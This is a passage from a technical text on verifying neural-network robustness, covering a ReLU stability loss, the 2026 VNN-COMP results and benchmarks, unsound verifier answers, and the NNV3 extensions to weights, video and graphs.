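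The product u·ℓ is negative only for an unstable unit. For ℓ = −2 and u = 2 the term is almost 1, for ℓ = −0.2 and u = 2 it is about −0.54, and for a clearly stable unit it is close to −1. Counting the unstable units would not work, because the count changes in jumps and provides no gradient for training. Interval arithmetic, which is used to compute ℓ and u, identifies every unstable unit, but its ranges are wide enough that the loss also penalises some stable ones.

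Xiao and colleagues tested this on the small MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs at ε = 0.1. They started from adversarial training and added one change at a time:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Unstable ReLUs | Solving time per image | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 99.17% | 1,518 | 2,970 s | 19.00% |
| + penalty on the size of the weights | 99.00% | 505 | 22.0 s | 82.17% |
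| + removal of tiny weights | 98.99% | 503 | 11.7 s | 89.13% |
| + removal of ReLUs that rarely change state | 98.94% | 278 | 6.4 s | 91.58% |
| + stability loss | 98.68% | 101 | 0.5 s | 94.33% |

The first row covers 100 images with a time limit of one hour per image, and the other rows cover all 10,000 test images with a limit of two minutes per image. The verifier could finish many more of its proofs, but the networks had not become noticeably more robust, since their accuracy under PGD attack stayed at about 95% throughout. Removing tiny weights halved the solving time because it left the solver with fewer variables, although the number of unstable ReLUs barely changed. In the last row, setting up each problem took about 5 seconds, ten times as long as solving it.

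On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the stability loss cut the average number of unstable ReLUs from 666 to 54 and raised the share of images proved robust from 7.09% to 20.27%. But standard accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%, which suggests that some of those unstable units had helped the network classify images correctly.

Larger networks could still be too hard for the solver. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the verifier proved 80.68% of images robust within the limit for the small network, but only 59.60% for a network with ten times as many ReLUs. The larger network resisted PGD on 93.25% of images, slightly more than the small one.

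The 2026 competition benchmark ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that stable ReLUs become unstable, without changing the function the network computes. Many tools have difficulty verifying the rewritten network, although both versions would be equally hard for a verifier that depended only on the function's values.

### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, has run every year since 2020. For the 2026 edition, described in a November 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues, the organisers ran 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. Most tools ran on a machine with one graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. The main track had 24 benchmarks containing 3,373 instances, each consisting of one network, one property and one time limit.

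On each benchmark, the tool with the most points scores 100 and the others score proportionally, so the highest possible total is 2,400. The table gives results for eight of the tools. "Solved" includes proofs and counterexamples.

| Tool | Score | Solved | Proofs | Wrong or invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 0 |
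| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 0 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 10 |

Vibecheck was built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and its own branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. Its score was within 3% of the winner's.

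SuperSimple verifies networks without splitting. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then CROWN with optimised slopes, and stops if all three fail. On a malware-classification benchmark, this settled 149 of 150 instances. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which uses small photographs in 100 classes, SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN each found 33 counterexamples. α,β-CROWN also found 127 proofs, while SuperSimple found none.

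The number of solved instances poorly reflects what these tools can do, because almost a third of the main track, 1,080 instances, comes from a single benchmark about classifying sentences. Its networks have only 128 hidden units and 30 inputs, because a separate language model has already turned each sentence into a list of numbers. The score gives this benchmark the same weight as one with 12 instances.

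### From five inputs to 150,528

These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the main benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, two ResNets | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
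| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Power-grid networks | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Binarised traffic-sign networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The ACAS Xu benchmark uses the aircraft-collision networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex. Each instance now has a time limit of 116 seconds. Three tools solved all 186 instances, and PyRAT, which is based on zonotopes, solved most in under three seconds each. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours on the networks for which it proved Property 1.

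The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet networks have eight residual blocks and 17 to 19 convolutional layers. The larger CIFAR-100 network has almost the same layout as the standard ResNet-18. The time limit is 100 seconds per image. The benchmark excludes images that plain CROWN could certify and keeps some with known adversarial examples to catch faulty verifiers. This selection is deliberately difficult, so a verifier that solves 80% of the CIFAR-100 images would probably solve a larger share of ordinary test images. However, the networks were trained with CROWN, which makes them easier to verify than most ResNets of their size.

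VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the competition, but its parameter count is a misleading measure of difficulty. About 90% of its parameters are in its three fully connected layers, while most of its ReLUs are in the convolutional layers. The instances also range from changes to one pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. Because VGG-16's filters are three by three, a one-pixel change reaches at most nine positions in the first convolutional layer and leaves every other unit in that layer unchanged. Proving all 18 instances with an average time limit of 20 minutes shows that a verifier can process a network of this size, but not that it can usually certify VGG-16 against changes to the whole image.

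The largest image generator, for example, has 68 million parameters but takes only five numbers as input, so a verifier can divide its five-dimensional input box into small pieces. The inputs are a distance and four values that describe the surroundings.

The vision transformers take 3,072 inputs but are tiny, with two or three layers of three attention heads each. They use batch normalisation instead of the usual layer normalisation, so the verifier does not have to divide by an uncertain number. Their ordinary accuracy is only about 60%. At ε = 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 instances within 100 seconds each, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70.

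ACT reported proofs for all 200, but this is weak evidence. The benchmark's designers removed the images that a simple CROWN-like method could certify and those on which a strong PGD attack succeeded. They warn that the benchmark may therefore not expose unsound verifiers, because there may be no known counterexample to contradict a false proof. ACT also gave ten wrong or invalid answers on other benchmarks. Its result still set the 100-point standard for this benchmark, which reduced α,β-CROWN's score to 61.5.

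Results on other activations remain uneven. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 instances for the power-grid networks, which contain sigmoids, sines and cosines. The traffic-sign networks use a sign function that turns every value into +1 or −1. No tool proved any property of these networks, although α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples.

### Networks trained for certificates

One would expect certified training to make the verifier's work easy. A new benchmark in 2026 tests this on six networks trained with MTL-IBP, which mixes an attack loss with interval bounds. All have the seven-layer design CNN7, and three are wider versions. Before the competition, the benchmark's author ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

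| Data and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 (6.58%) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 (14.33%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 (1.34%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 (1.32%) |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 (2.36%) |
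| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 (4.01%) |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 properties timed out, or 4.99%. Those timeouts alone amount to about 35 days of running time.

The timeouts also make it impossible to tell which of the first two networks is more robust. The wide network's certified accuracy is almost six percentage points lower, but it has more than twice as many undecided images. If every undecided image were robust, the wide network's robust accuracy would be 74.61%, compared with 72.62% for the standard network. At 8/255 there are few timeouts, and the extra width makes little difference.

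The competition used ten images per network: two that α,β-CROWN had previously settled in under 10 seconds, two in 10 to 100 seconds, three in 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three on which it had timed out. The time limit averaged six minutes. α,β-CROWN won, solving 38 of the 60 instances (63%), while Vibecheck solved 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples and no proofs. α,β-CROWN had settled 95% of ordinary test images beforehand, but its competition score was much lower because it had already timed out on 18 of the 60 instances.

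### Wrong answers

Bugs can make even a complete verifier give wrong answers. Eight of the 13 tools lost points for incorrect results or invalid counterexamples. Agate, an unfinished newcomer, had 955 such errors, and its author attributes the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. NeuralSAT had 94, of which 86 were on the sentence benchmark. The penalty of 150 points for each error cancelled the 9,630 points it had earned on that benchmark, leaving it with a score of zero there. If it had answered "unknown" in those 86 cases, it would have finished third overall instead of fourth.

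False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they usually learn that a proof is false only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Two benchmarks address this problem. One turns 100 random logic formulas with known answers into ReLU networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their hardness proof. Four tools solved all 100, while SuperSimple gave 14 wrong or invalid answers. The other, SoundnessBench, includes counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks. NeuralSAT lost points on eight of the benchmark's 60 instances, and α,β-CROWN received its only main-track penalty there.

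Some answers that counted as proofs were not proofs. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its author describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", but the competition credited SobolBox with 115 proofs on ACAS Xu. NNV also has a statistical mode, whose answers hold only with a stated probability.

Rounding causes a different problem. In earlier years, a counterexample could lie slightly outside the property's input limits and still count. One tool could then prove the property while another found a counterexample just outside the ball, and both would be right under the rules. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the limits. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime. If the output violates the property with no error allowed, the counterexample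 is valid and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output violates the property only when they allow an error of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot be used against another tool's proof.

This makes the results repeatable but does not protect the proofs from rounding errors. PyRAT's claimed protection against rounding errors covers only runs on an ordinary processor, although the tool can also use a graphics processor. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require each verifier to write out its proofs in a form that a separate program can check.

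### Changes to weights, videos and graphs

Most of these benchmarks concern changes to the input of a fixed network. In September 2026, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, extended the NNV verifier to several other questions. NNV represents a set of values as a star:

x = c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …, with linear inequalities on the α's

A zonotope is a star whose only inequalities keep each unknown between −1 and 1. Stars can also have more general inequalities, so they can represent a split exactly. In the two-unit example, where the inputs are α₁ and α₂, the case with the first ReLU active adds the inequality α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0.

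NNV3 handles uncertain weights by adding variables for how far each weight may be from its stated value. On an MNIST network with five hidden layers, Tumlin and colleagues let the weights in one layer vary by 0.2% of their range, about the rounding error of 8-bit storage. They used NNV3 to prove that 69 of 100 images kept their correct class, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The test covers rounding of the stored weights but not rounding during 8-bit calculations.

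For video, the star represents a whole clip. NNV3 certified seven of ten four-frame clips of handwritten digits at each of three radii up to 3/255, in under 40 seconds per clip on average. More frames or larger images require more unknowns and more memory. NNV3 also covers graph networks, whose inputs are values attached to the nodes and links of a network such as a power grid. It can also check whether a prediction would change if a person's sensitive attributes were different. On two small classifiers for census data, it proved that the prediction would stay the same for 89% and 87% of the people tested.

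The statistical mode can handle networks too large for these methods. It took about two minutes to check each of three properties for TinyYOLO, an object detector. The guarantee is that, with 99.9% confidence, a randomly drawn input has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output in the computed set. This still allows rare adversarial examples, and an attacker does not draw inputs at random.

NNV3 covers more kinds of network than most verifiers, but it is not among the fastest. In its exact mode, it timed out on 9 of 20 instances of one ACAS Xu property with a 15-minute limit. Its faster approximate mode proved 10 of the 20 in less than a second each on average. It does not yet support attention layers, so it cannot verify transformers.
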